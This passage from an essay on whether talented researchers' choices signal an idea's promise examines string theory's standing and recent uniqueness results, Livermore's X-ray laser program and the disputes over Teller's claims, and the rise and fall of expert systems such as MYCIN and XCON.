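where v is the list of five numbers and M is a table of 25 constants that the students would estimate from the history of research. If the constants linking jobs, grants and publications are positive, these three can drive one another upwards even when there are no experiments and the theory is not improving. Loeb noted that senior researchers can artificially boost all three, and so suggested giving the most weight to experiments and theory.

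Loeb did not estimate his model's constants, so it gives no evidence that string theory is a bubble. Woit liked Loeb's diagnosis but not his remedy. He remarked in *Theory Bubbles* (Woit, 2012) that if he could design the model, he could make it support any conclusion he wanted. In the comments, a physicist writing as Bee argued that better ratings would not help, because researchers have the wrong incentives. Bee said that changing fields is very hard after a second temporary post, so people have to promote the field they are in. Woit agreed, but was more surprised by how few people move on after getting tenure. Their jobs are safe by then, so career pressure cannot fully explain why they stay. They may still believe in the theory, or learning another subject may take too much effort.

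### The case for strings

Defenders of string theory rely mainly on its theoretical successes, and the calculation of black-hole entropy is probably the most impressive. In the 1970s Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking concluded that a black hole has an entropy, a measure of the number of hidden internal arrangements it could have. In the natural units of quantum gravity,

entropy = area of the horizon / 4

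Their argument did not identify the arrangements. In 1996 Strominger and Cumrun Vafa counted them for one kind of black hole, using strings and related objects, and obtained the formula exactly, including the factor of 4. They had no constant they could adjust to force the agreement. However, the black hole was highly symmetric, electrically charged and five-dimensional, unlike any that astronomers observe. The calculation also tested string theory against another theoretical result, since nobody has measured a black hole's entropy.

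In 1997 Juan Maldacena proposed the gauge–gravity correspondence, a conjecture that string theory in a certain curved space is exactly equivalent to a quantum field theory without gravity on the boundary of that space. Theorists can then turn a hard problem on one side into an easier one on the other. They have used this to study the hot soup of quarks and gluons that forms when heavy nuclei collide. Woit correctly points out that the collision research tests whether strings are useful for calculating with an established theory of the strong force, not whether they unify physics. But the correspondence also gives physicists a precise definition of quantum gravity in at least one kind of universe, though that universe's overall curvature differs from ours.

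The rival approaches also have serious gaps. In loop quantum gravity, the best known of them, area and volume come in discrete units, but its supporters have not shown convincingly that ordinary smooth space emerges at large scales. They can obtain the black-hole formula too, but in the standard calculation they have to choose a constant to get the factor of 4. These gaps make the decision to work on string theory easier to understand, though they don't make the theory true. Daniel Whiteson, an experimental physicist who works on ATLAS, gave a more general defence in Gizmodo's *Whatever Happened to String Theory*, observing that group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, was a curiosity for a century before it became essential to particle physics.

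In *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence*, the philosopher Richard Dawid argues that string theory is probably viable, although he does not give it the same status as theories that experiments have confirmed. He argues that scientists trust even a well-tested theory in new situations partly because they have looked hard for alternatives and found none. They trust it more if it has also explained things it was not designed to explain. Dawid thinks string theory meets both conditions.

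### Talent as evidence

Dawid does not argue that string theory is right because brilliant people believe in it, but his argument depends on talent all the same. A failure to find alternatives is informative only if capable people searched for them. Suppose that the chance that a good alternative exists is 50%. If it does exist, a thorough search would find it 80% of the time, and a thin search 20% of the time. When neither finds anything, the probability that no good alternative exists becomes

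after a thorough search: 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 83%

after a thin search: 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 56%

If Smolin's figures are representative, few of the most promising young theorists were looking outside string theory, so the search for alternatives was relatively thin. This weakens the argument that there are none. Defenders can reply that thousands of physicists never joined, and that they would have found a better idea by now if one were within their reach. But most of those physicists were working on other problems, and the few who studied quantum gravity divided their efforts among several approaches.

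The critics Loeb and Smolin think the ability of string theorists makes the waste greater if the theory is wrong, and they do not count it as evidence for the theory. Nobody can check the claim about waste, because it depends on what those physicists would have achieved in other work. The history of string theory also gives some reason not to judge a theory by how many or how few people work on it. Almost nobody worked on string theory in 1980, although the cancellation that persuaded so many people four years later was already there to find.

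String theory still attracts distinguished people. Jiang (2026), in a Chinese news report on the Strings 2026 conference in Shanghai, lists Gross, Witten, Strominger, Vafa, Maldacena and Ashoke Sen among the invited speakers. The first three were already prominent in the subject in 1985. Their presence shows that they are still interested, but it is not a fresh judgement by people who could easily have chosen another subject. Dawid reports that string theorists have become more guarded since the 1990s and now tend to call the theory worth pursuing rather than probably correct.

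### Opinion in 2025 and 2026

Two surveys have asked physicists for the best candidate for a theory of quantum gravity. *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (Chen, Halper and Afshordi, 2025) collected forms from 85 of the 151 participants at a 2024 conference on black holes. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) put similar questions to readers of *Physics Magazine* and members of the American Physical Society in the summer of 2025, and 1,675 people responded.

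| Best candidate | Chen and colleagues (78 answers) | Afshordi and colleagues (1,664 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| String theory or M-theory | 21% | 19% |
| Loop quantum gravity | 6% | 13% |
| Other named quantum theories | 13% | 10% |
| Gravity is not quantum | 9% | 18% |
| Other | 27% | 12% |
| No opinion | 24% | 29% |

In both surveys, string theory received more votes than any other named theory, and about half of all the votes that went to a named theory (16 of 31 and 315 of 699). But four out of five respondents did not choose it. Neither sample was random, and most of those who answered the larger survey probably do not work on quantum gravity. The question can also be read in different ways, since a physicist can call string theory the best candidate and still think it is probably wrong.

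### Deriving strings from general principles

Some theorists are using a version of Chew's method to ask whether strings are the only solution to general conditions on collisions. Their usual target is Veneziano's formula of 1968,

amplitude = Γ(−s) Γ(−t) / Γ(−s−t)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to all numbers, s is the square of the collision energy and t measures how much momentum the particles exchange, both in suitable units. The amplitude has poles where s is 0, 1, 2 and so on, so those numbers are the squared masses of its particles. The highest spin also rises by one at each step, which gives the straight lines that Chew and Frautschi had drawn for hadrons.

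Cheung and colleagues derived this formula from two main assumptions. The first, ultrasoftness, is that scattering becomes rarer at high energies much faster than in any theory of point particles. The second is that the contribution from a given mass vanishes only at certain values of t, where they proved it must vanish in any consistent amplitude of this type. Together the assumptions lead to Veneziano's formula and, for gravity, to its counterpart for closed strings.

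Woit told Wolchover that the use of ultrasoftness was "sophistry". Strings were already known to have this property, so assuming it makes the conclusion less surprising. Cheung answers that the team states its assumptions openly, so anyone who dislikes the conclusion can drop an assumption and see what follows.

In *String Theory from Maximal Supersymmetry*, Elvang, Herderschee and Morales (2026) assumed nothing about high energies beyond general consistency conditions. They started from field theories with the most supersymmetry possible and added a technical condition on collisions involving six particles. Their numerical limits on the theory's low-energy behaviour narrowed towards the values given by Veneziano's formula. Wolchover writes that they showed strings to be the only possibility, but they say only that the results "strongly suggest" it.

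The proof came in October 2026, when Huang, Wan and colleagues turned the six-particle condition into an exact equation and solved it in *Infrared Consistency and the Uniqueness of String Amplitudes* (2026). With some assumptions about high energies, Veneziano's formula is the only solution. The uniqueness result is weaker for gravity, the force that made string theory attractive as a unified theory. There the same method also allows an amplitude with infinitely many spins at a single mass, and to exclude it they had to assume that the lightest massive level contains only a finite number of spins.

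All these results concern a simplified version of the amplitudes that leaves out rarer quantum processes. Experiments have also found no supersymmetry in nature, let alone the maximum amount. Astrid Eichhorn, who works on a rival theory called asymptotic safety, raised a more basic objection with Wolchover: space may fluctuate so violently at the smallest scales that the idea of particles colliding in a flat background makes no sense. Grant Remmen, one of Cheung's co-authors, replied that any complete theory of quantum gravity should still predict what happens when space is flat.

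*This Week's Hype* (Woit, 2026) dismissed the argument from uniqueness as nonsense and accused the field's leaders of spending decades on a dead end. Several of the researchers behind the results told Wolchover they are agnostic about whether string theory describes the real universe. Latham Boyle, a physicist at Edinburgh who thinks string theorists have taken a wrong turn, does not believe the results make the theory likely to be true. But he considers it a very special piece of mathematics and would not be surprised if it were one of the ingredients of nature.

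## The nuclear-pumped X-ray laser at Livermore

The X-ray laser was the most famous idea of the 1980s at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California. Physicists there hoped to turn part of a nuclear bomb's energy into beams of X-rays that would destroy Soviet missiles in flight, but the laser never became a weapon. Each test required an underground nuclear explosion, and the results were secret. Edward Teller, the hydrogen bomb physicist, promoted the laser in Washington before Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), his missile defence programme, in 1983.

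### O-Group

Lowell Wood, a Livermore physicist and protégé of Teller's, founded and led O-Group, a branch of the laboratory's physics department. He recruited through the Hertz Foundation, a charity that pays for graduate study in the applied sciences. Teller sat on its board. Wood interviewed applicants, so he met very able students just as they were deciding what to work on.

One of them was Peter Hagelstein, an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who applied for a fellowship in 1974. After he won it, Wood offered him a summer job at Livermore, which he had never heard of. When Hagelstein arrived and saw the barbed wire and armed guards, he guessed that the laboratory worked on weapons and nearly left, but he stayed because he met interesting people. The science writer Hecht recounts in *The History of the X-ray Laser* that Wood told Hagelstein to pick a scheme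 for an X-ray laser, assume it would fail and try to learn something from it. Hagelstein worked through 45 schemes before his computer codes suggested that one might work. The promise of a bomb-driven laser had not drawn him to Livermore, so his arrival was no evidence that the approach was promising.

Broad (1984) reported in the *New York Times* that the group had about 50 young scientists, mostly in their twenties, and that the only women were secretaries. Many worked through the night, when it was easier to monopolise the laboratory's huge computers. Lawrence West, who had graduated at the top of his class at Caltech, said he sometimes worked 30 hours at a stretch. Wood gave people responsibility early. Thomas Weaver, at 34 one of the oldest members, ran R Program, a separate team of more than 100 people who developed and tested the X-ray laser. Weaver said Wood was confident that even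 a new graduate could make a difference.

Some members had moral reasons for the work. West had been uneasy about weapons, but he told Broad that O-Group was making "anti-weapons" that could eliminate nuclear missiles without waiting for a treaty. None of the young designers had ever seen a nuclear explosion. They also worked on astrophysics, spaceship propulsion and supercomputers, West's main subject. O-Group's headcount of 50 therefore overstates how many brilliant people had chosen the X-ray laser, and most of those who chose it had learned about it from Wood.

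### One bomb, many beams

In a laser, an outside source of energy excites many atoms, and light passing through them makes them release that energy as more light of the same kind. The shorter the wavelength, the more energy the atoms need and the faster it must arrive. X-rays have very short wavelengths, and a nuclear explosion is one of the few energy sources powerful and fast enough to produce an X-ray laser beam. The explosion destroys the laser, so each device can fire only once.

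In the proposed defence, a single bomb in space would power several dozen beams, each aimed at a different missile. Each missile could carry up to a dozen warheads, so one explosion might stop hundreds. This promised to solve an old problem in missile defence: an attacker could add warheads more cheaply than a defender could add interceptors.

Critics asked how anyone could aim dozens of beams at once at distant targets moving independently. They also noted that X-rays cannot travel far through the atmosphere, so Soviet engineers could build faster missiles that finished burning before the laser could reach them. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the hydrogen bomb with Teller, questioned the Livermore team for two days in February 1983. Hagelstein convinced him that the physics was sound, but Bethe still thought the weapon was unlikely to stop a Soviet attack. The group's scientific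 ability was good evidence that the physics was sound but much weaker evidence that the weapon could stop an attack, which also depended on engineering, cost and the Soviet response.

### Claims before the SDI speech

Livermore's first test, in September 1978, produced no data because the equipment failed. On 14 November 1980 the laboratory tested two designs, one by the physicist George Chapline and one by Hagelstein. Hecht writes that both succeeded, and that Livermore chose Hagelstein's because its beam was more intense. Teller and Wood soon began promoting the laser to the new Reagan administration. In February 1981 the magazine *Aviation Week* published a leaked account of the test and the plan for missile defence.

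The laboratory's formal advice was more cautious than its promoters' claims. In 1982 Roy Woodruff, the associate director in charge of nuclear design, led a review for a White House panel. The review concluded that $150 million to $200 million a year for six years would be enough to determine whether the weapon was feasible. That September Teller met Reagan and reportedly told him that the weapon could be ready in five years.

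In his speech on 23 March 1983, Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Accounts differ on how much Teller had influenced him. Ray Pollock, an official who attended the September meeting, thought Teller had confused the president, and Teller himself later played down his role. According to Hecht, Reagan supported research on the laser but resisted putting a new generation of nuclear weapons in space because he wanted to abolish all nuclear weapons.

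### Teller's letters and Woodruff's corrections

Livermore's next test failed three days after the speech, again because of its sensors, but one on 16 December 1983 appeared to succeed. Six days later Teller wrote to George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigated government programmes for Congress, later examined the letter and the dispute that followed. According to its 1988 report, *Strategic Defense Initiative Program*, Teller wrote that three measured quantities were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. He told the auditors that, as a theoretical physicist, he considered the basic scientific question answered once the laser had worked.

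Woodruff drafted a correction on 28 December. He wanted to change Teller's phrase to "solid qualitative agreement", and to say that many physics questions remained open and that nobody had established a military use for the laser. He thought Livermore still had to do critical experiments before it could judge whether a weapon was feasible, and that engineering could begin only after that. The laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that he not send the letter, explaining that Keyworth was a knowledgeable physicist who already knew Teller to be a "technical optimist". Woodruff did not send it.

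A year later Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms negotiator, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser. He described Super-Excalibur, which would be much brighter than Excalibur, the programme's original goal at Livermore. Brightness here means the power that a beam concentrates in a given direction. He told Nitze that a module the size of an executive desk "could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force". Super-Excalibur was then mainly theoretical. Livermore had begun experiments on possible components but had not tested the concept in a nuclear explosion.

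In his reply to Nitze, dated 31 January 1985, Woodruff wrote that Livermore could not reach even the first brightness goal in the twentieth century at current funding. He said an additional $150 million or so a year for several years would make the goal achievable in the foreseeable future, and a complete weapon would take more years and several billion dollars beyond that. He called the desk-sized device "Not impossible, but very unlikely".

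Batzel preferred that Woodruff not send this letter either. He objected to Woodruff bringing up budgets with Nitze, since such requests normally went through the Department of Energy, and suggested that Woodruff make his case in person. Woodruff briefed Nitze for about two hours on 7 February but left nothing in writing. He did not write to McFarlane, because he assumed that Batzel would object again.

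### What the auditors found

GAO's audit suggests that Teller was not the only one who exaggerated. On 13 January 1984, about two weeks after drafting his first correction, Woodruff sent Keyworth and other officials his own memorandum. It described two of the three measurements as "in excellent quantitative agreement with predictions", wording that was if anything stronger than Teller's. But Woodruff called the agreement on the third only qualitative and said more experiments were needed to determine whether the weapon was feasible.

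Other official statements resembled Teller's. In June 1982, Weaver gave a White House panel a date for reaching the first brightness goal. By February 1983 the date had slipped by a few years, but it still fell within the period that Teller later gave Nitze. These estimates assumed money and support that Livermore never received. Soon after Teller's letters of December 1984, Woodruff and other managers began including Super-Excalibur's brightness goal in their own presentations, without giving a date. In a draft circulated only inside the laboratory, Woodruff wrote that it was "much too early to sell this as anything more than a concept".

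The auditors also asked Livermore scientists who knew the programme whether the disputed statements were accurate, and found no general agreement. Most of those who gave an opinion thought that reaching Super-Excalibur's brightness within a few years was conceivable or not impossible, especially with considerable support. These were weak endorsements, since Woodruff had also said "not impossible" of the desk-sized weapon while considering it very unlikely.

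GAO judged Teller's statements against the laboratory's official ones, without determining whether either set was correct. Their similarity does not show that Teller was right, because the whole laboratory may have been too optimistic. On some points the official view clearly differed from Teller's. George Miller, who succeeded Woodruff, told the auditors that the laser had not been ready for engineering in 1983 and still was not in 1988. In February 1986 Batzel told a House committee that no data supported the desk-sized weapon, though he later said that no data refuted it either.

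Representative Pete Stark asked GAO to retract the audit in 1989, calling it inaccurate and biased. According to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs*, the agency refused but acknowledged that some of the scientists it had interviewed might since have changed their opinions.

### The faulty readings

The measuring instruments had to work beside a nuclear explosion, in the short time before it destroyed them. Part of the apparatus could glow when heated, and that light made the laser look brighter than it was. George Maenchen, a Livermore scientist, warned of this after the December 1983 test. Los Alamos, the other main weapons design laboratory, used a different method in August 1984 and saw little or no sign of a laser.

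Livermore continued to report good results for some time. In April 1985 Wood briefed William Casey, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency, on the energy and efficiency that the tests had supposedly achieved. The laboratory later found that the underlying readings were wrong and revised them that summer. GAO reports that Wood's figures matched what Livermore believed at the time, and that most of the scientists interviewed considered his energy figure technically correct given the uncorrected data, but some thought his listeners could have misunderstood him.

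GAO's *SDI Program* (1986) concluded that the instruments had no "design flaw" as such but that past calculations of the laser's power had been inaccurate. Livermore had presented results to SDI officials in June 1985 and given them revised data in July. By December the problem was public, and 30 members of Congress asked the Pentagon to postpone the next test until the laboratory had fixed it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congressmen’s Effort to Delay Laser Test Rejected by Pentagon*, the Pentagon refused because it intended to address the problems in the test itself. That test, on 28 December 1985, showed that the beam was dimmer than scientists had believed, and later attempts to focus it failed.

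The tests may have produced a laser, though accounts differ. None of the critics GAO interviewed in 1986 doubted that lasing had occurred, but the Los Angeles Times' *Spate of Highly Publicized Tests* reported that leading government scientists doubted their colleagues had ever produced a usable laser. Joseph Nilsen, a Livermore physicist, maintains that the laboratory made the first X-ray laser with a nuclear explosion. His *Reminiscing about the early years of the X-ray laser* (2002) also cites a 1997 paper in which Soviet weapons scientists reported succeeding with the same general method in 1987. This is decent evidence that the principle works, but it reveals little about whether the American beam could ever have destroyed a missile.

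### Secrecy and a powerful patron

Despite the secrecy, scientists with access to the data were able to find the error. Maenchen, Los Alamos and a panel of government advisers all identified problems, but secrecy limited who could hear about them. GAO could not even explain publicly why it had found no design flaw. In 1987 an American Physical Society panel with access to secret data reported that many of the laser's physical principles still needed validation. Gwynne notes in *Physicists Question SDI Weapons* that the panel's report also cast doubt on several assumptions behind SDI. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Scientists Uncover Serious Errors in Controversial Study on SDI*, Wood and Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos replied that the report contained errors of up to a factor of 100. Readers without a security clearance had little basis for deciding who was right.

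The classification rules also restricted cautious people more than enthusiasts. In a 1985 letter to the *Wall Street Journal*, Wood gave impressive power figures for another Livermore device, the free-electron laser. Several informed observers told the *Los Angeles Times* that his figures were wrong but the rules prevented them from giving the right ones. Andrew Sessler, who worked on the device, complained to Batzel that Wood had no part in the experiment and had not consulted its lead scientists. Sessler's team could not publish its own results, and he asked, "Can I now talk freely about the experiment?"

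Teller's standing made his claims even harder to correct. He had helped found the laboratory and could write directly to the president's advisers, while Woodruff needed Batzel's consent to reply in writing. Officials could reread Teller's letters and pass them on, but only the people in the room heard Woodruff's spoken replies. Woodruff also told GAO that he could not arrange a meeting with Casey.

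George Dacey and John Foster, who investigated for the Department of Energy in 1987, were more sympathetic to Batzel. Dacey found that Batzel had acted within his authority, but thought fuller documentation of Woodruff's views would have made the record more complete. Foster reported that the officials who received the claims did not feel misled and were used to hearing from advocates of "visionary" technology. Foster was not a disinterested judge, since he had once directed Livermore.

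Woodruff resigned as associate director in October 1985, but his complaint did not reach the newspapers until October 1987, nearly four years after Teller's first letter. Secrecy alone cannot explain the delay, because the Manhattan Project was also secret but changed course quickly when an approach failed. At Livermore, the laser's main advocate had direct access to the White House, while his critics had to go through a director who saw no need to contradict him in writing.

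### Costs and the end of the programme

The government kept the laser's budget secret, so no complete public account of its cost exists. GAO reported that SDI was giving the weapons laboratories $38 million in the 1986 fiscal year, including $20 million for Livermore's X-ray laser, on top of the Department of Energy's own spending. The Pentagon proposed to transfer another $62 million, mostly for X-ray laser research at Livermore. With the $38 million, that would make $100 million, the amount Teller had reportedly asked Reagan for in 1985. By one published figure, funding peaked at $349 million in 1987, though that may include other work on nuclear beam weapons.

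The budget of March 1988 ended development of the laser as a weapon, and R Program closed, though some research continued. *Senator Johnston on NDEW Research* (2006) reproduces the Energy Department's answers to a Senate committee in May 1991. Congress had appropriated $90.7 million that year for all nuclear directed-energy research, of which the X-ray laser was one part, and had abolished its separate budget line. The department said it was studying these weapons to assess the threat they might pose to American forces. It planned one X-ray laser test for 1992, but the United States stopped nuclear testing that year before the test took place.

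The department had used a similar justification in 1986, arguing that only its own research could show what Soviet scientists might achieve. But according to Nilsen, the Soviet programme set out to discover whether anyone could build the laser described in the leaked *Aviation Week* article. Each country thus had reason to treat the other's interest as evidence of the laser's promise, although Soviet interest was partly a response to American claims.

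### The laboratory X-ray lasers

Livermore also built X-ray lasers that needed no bomb. On 13 July 1984 a team that included Hagelstein and Dennis Matthews fired Novette, a large laser built for fusion research, at a thin target. This produced a beam of soft X-rays, which have longer wavelengths than medical X-rays. Matthews described the work at an open conference that October. At the same conference, Szymon Suckewer of Princeton University reported a similar result with a much smaller laser.

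The Livermore beam was missing the wavelength at which theory had predicted the strongest signal. Physics Today (1985) reported this "humbling" failure within months, and that it was prompting researchers to re-examine their atomic models. Researchers did not solve the problem until 1992. Nilsen explains in *X-ray lasers* that they then began to heat the target with a weak pulse before the main one, which produced a more even cloud of hot gas through which the missing wavelength could travel.

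Later laboratory X-ray lasers fit on a table and can fire 100 times a second. Nilsen also credits the wider programme with aerogels, which are extremely light solids, better X-ray microscopes and new methods of digital mammography. SDI paid for most American research on X-ray lasers in the 1980s, and Hecht notes that Livermore started its laboratory project only after the bomb-driven laser had worked. But Geoffrey Pert at the University of Hull had already reported signs of X-ray amplification in 1980, and Suckewer's group was close behind Livermore, so scientists would probably have developed laboratory X-ray lasers without the weapon.

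## Expert systems, 1965–1993

Expert systems attracted many able computer scientists in the same years as the X-ray laser. Their results were public, whereas few people outside the weapons laboratories could check Livermore's claims for the laser. By 1980 a program called MYCIN had matched specialists at choosing antibiotics, and another, XCON, was beginning to check orders at a computer manufacturer. Researchers from Stanford and MIT founded companies to sell software for building expert systems, along with special computers to run that software. By 1993 the best known of these companies had gone bankrupt, merged or turned to other products.

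### Rules and certainty factors

An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base holds the rules, and the inference engine is a general program that applies them to a particular case. In principle, people can add rules without changing the engine.

The three rules below belong to an invented system that advises on damp houses. The number after each rule is a certainty factor, which measures how strongly the conditions support the conclusion, from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true).

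1. If the damp is near the floor and the wall has salt stains, water is rising from the ground (0.8).
2. If the wall has no waterproof layer at its base, water is rising from the ground (0.5).
3. If water is rising from the ground and the soil outside is higher than the floor, digging away the soil will cure the damp (0.7).

The inference engine can work backwards from a question. To find out whether digging will help, it looks for a rule with that conclusion and finds rule 3, which requires knowing whether water is rising from the ground. Rules 1 and 2 can settle that, so the engine asks the owner about their conditions. Suppose the owner is sure of every answer except the salt stains, which she puts at 0.9. The engine takes the lowest certainty among a rule's conditions and multiplies it by the rule's own factor:

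rule 1: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

rule 2: 1 × 0.5 = 0.5

Both rules support the same conclusion, so the second closes half of the gap that the first left:

water is rising: 0.72 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.72) = 0.86

digging will help: 0.86 × 0.7 = 0.60

MYCIN reasoned backwards in this way, while XCON worked forwards from the facts, applying whichever rules fitted them. Either kind of system can explain its conclusions by displaying the rules it used.

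The arithmetic treats rules 1 and 2 as separate pieces of evidence, so if salt stains appear mainly on walls without a waterproof layer, the system counts some evidence twice. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, MYCIN's designers first tried to interpret the numbers as probabilities and gradually gave this up. One of them, Shortliffe, later set out the method's limits with Heckerman in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, and they recommended networks that follow probability theory instead.

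### DENDRAL and the case for knowledge

Many early researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) looked for reasoning methods that would work on any problem. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, came to a different view through DENDRAL, a project he began in 1965 with the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Chemists use a mass spectrometer to break a compound into fragments and weigh them, then try to work out how its atoms were joined. A program could list every possible arrangement and test each one, but the list grows quickly as atoms are added. Ten carbon atoms and 22 hydrogen atoms can form 75 different molecules, while 20 carbons and 42 hydrogens can form 366,319.

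Feigenbaum's group gave DENDRAL chemists' rules for discarding most arrangements of atoms early. In the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), the transcript of a meeting of expert system pioneers, his colleague Peter Friedland explained that such rules let a program get through a huge range of possibilities without searching all of it. The group concluded that a program's performance depends more on the subject knowledge it contains than on the sophistication of its reasoning. In *Implications for AI Research* (2026), a history of the expert systems boom, Senator recalls the slogan of the time, "in the knowledge lies the power".

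DENDRAL was good evidence that chemical knowledge helps a program do chemistry. It was weaker evidence that specialist knowledge would help programs in other subjects, because chemists already had an exact notation for molecules and could test each proposed structure against a measurement.

Feigenbaum hoped for much more than useful programs. He said at the 2018 meeting that for three decades he had been aiming for "the smartest possible X, whatever X was", and that he always had in mind a paper by the mathematician I. J. Good about machines that would surpass every human intellectually. He was recalling this long afterwards, but it explains why the group compared its programs with the best specialists rather than average ones.

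### MYCIN against the physicians

MYCIN, built at Stanford in the 1970s, advised physicians on antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis. *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) describes a version with 200 rules, and by 1978 MYCIN had almost 500. One rule assigns an organism to a particular family of bacteria, with a certainty of 0.8, based on its shape, its reaction to a stain and its need for oxygen.

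In an early test of MYCIN on blood infections, the judges knew which advice came from the program, so the results were hard to interpret. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes a better test. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. Five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student read the same summaries that went into MYCIN, and each chose a treatment. Each case then had ten prescriptions: these eight, MYCIN's, and the treatment the patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that one of the prescribers was a program.

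| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases where most judges accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the five faculty specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Treatment the patient received | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
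| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but only two ratings out of 80 separated it from the best specialist, and all the ratings came from the same ten cases. The test therefore shows only that MYCIN was about as good as the specialists. The judges also disagreed a good deal with one another. In one case, four of them prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, and the other four rejected its advice because they wanted to add a second drug.

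The test was fair but measured a narrow skill, because someone else had already suspected meningitis, ordered the laboratory work and written the summary. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that they had not examined whether physicians would accept the program, what it would cost or who would be legally responsible. Physicians never used it in routine practice. Senator suggests that such programs did little for doctors partly because diagnosis is only a small part of their job. Feigenbaum recalled a similar disappointment with a secret project to detect Soviet submarines. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, found that the program did better than the people at the shore stations, but the Navy did not use it.

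### XCON at Digital Equipment

XCON did go into daily use. Digital Equipment Corporation let customers choose a computer's components from a long list, and some orders included incompatible parts or lacked essential ones. Technical editors checked the orders by hand, which delayed production, and several attempts to automate the job had failed. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University then wrote XCON, a rule-based program first called R1, which added missing parts to each order and worked out where every component should go.

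Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95% to 98% accuracy, and that it saved Digital an estimated $25 million a year. The page does not explain how the savings were calculated. Digital sold computers to AI laboratories and gained a reputation as a leader in the field, so it had an interest in presenting XCON as a success. But Digital is unlikely to have put 80,000 orders through a program that did not work.

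The number of rules grew quickly. *R1 And Beyond*, by Polit, a Digital employee, gives about 750 rules at delivery in 1980, about 1,000 a year later and 2,500 when he was writing, around 1984. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway and colleagues, 1987) reports 6,200 rules by 1987, about half of which changed every year. Digital's staff were therefore changing about 3,100 rules a year, roughly four times as many as the original program had contained.

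### From the laboratories to the stock market

Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, an MIT thesis based partly on interviews with participants, traces how researchers turned these results into companies. Four of them, with their founders' origins and the money they raised, were:

| Company | Founded | Founders came from | Product | Money raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelliCorp | 1980 | Stanford | Software for building expert systems | $9 million from its 1983 flotation and $22.7 million from a second share sale |
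| Teknowledge | 1981 | Stanford | Software for building expert systems | About $14 million from four large corporations, then a flotation in 1986 |
| Symbolics | 1980 | MIT | Lisp machines | More than $70 million in venture funding |
| Lisp Machines Inc. | 1980 | MIT | Lisp machines | About $40 million |

AI researchers favoured the programming language Lisp because it let them change programs easily. Lisp machines were computers designed to run Lisp fast.

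Many of the founders were distinguished. Feigenbaum helped to found IntelliCorp and Teknowledge. McDermott and Raj Reddy, a pioneer of speech recognition, helped to found a fifth company, Carnegie Group. Feigenbaum and Reddy shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, in 1994. About twenty Stanford researchers founded Teknowledge, and fourteen people from MIT's AI laboratory joined Symbolics soon after it started.

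These moves were a poor guide to the prospects of expert systems. DARPA had begun to cut its support for AI research in the late 1970s, and Phillips reports that researchers turned to industry to continue their work. Some would probably have gone to companies whatever they thought of the market. Friedland helped found both Stanford companies, so treating them as separate signs of confidence would count some of the same people twice. The MIT group founded its companies because other laboratories kept asking for its machines, but this demand came mostly from other AI researchers.

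Outside money then made the field more attractive. Feigenbaum co-wrote a book warning of Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, which helped attract government and corporate funding. General Motors paid $3 million for 11% of Teknowledge in 1984, and two years later the company sold shares to the public at 81 times annualised operating earnings. Senator puts investment in 1985 at around $1 billion. Forecasts made in 1986 for the 1990 AI market ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion. Phillips estimates that actual revenues averaged around $400 million, though she warns that reputable magazines gave very different figures for the same year.

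AI specialists were so scarce that they could choose among sponsors. At Digital, several groups competed for the same few people, and the company started training its own with a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. Senator thinks the researchers' confidence that they could pick their projects discouraged potential sponsors.

In Software Memories' *AI memories*, an industry analyst of the period recalls that Teknowledge had the support of famous Stanford professors, and that he earned his largest investment banking bonus by helping it raise money. Its standard demonstration was a Wine Advisor, which used about 40 rules to pick a wine for a meal. When he suggested something more serious, the company said it lacked the resources. He writes that he should have paid more attention to this, because a company that could not spare the effort to build a convincing example of its own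 product was unlikely to make building one easy for its customers.

### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Most of these software companies sold shells, expert systems without any rules. The customer had to supply the knowledge, which was most of the work. Turning what experts know into explicit rules was difficult and expensive, a problem researchers called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. The analyst at Software Memories thinks the approach wrongly assumed that the rules already existed in experts' heads. For example, a specialist who can recognise a failing machine by its sound may never have put the difference into words.

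Even clearly stated rules could interact badly. A reader who had worked on moving XCON from Carnegie Mellon to Digital recalled in a comment on the analyst's page that McDermott would interview an expert and add rules, and the program would then loop until someone spent hours finding out why. The system was supposed to pick the best rule by itself, but the programmers introduced a kind of clock that forced the rules to run in a fixed order. Some of the hardest parts of the job ended up in ordinary Lisp code. This is one person's memory of events decades earlier, but it agrees with the difficulty that Digital's own staff reported in taking over the program.

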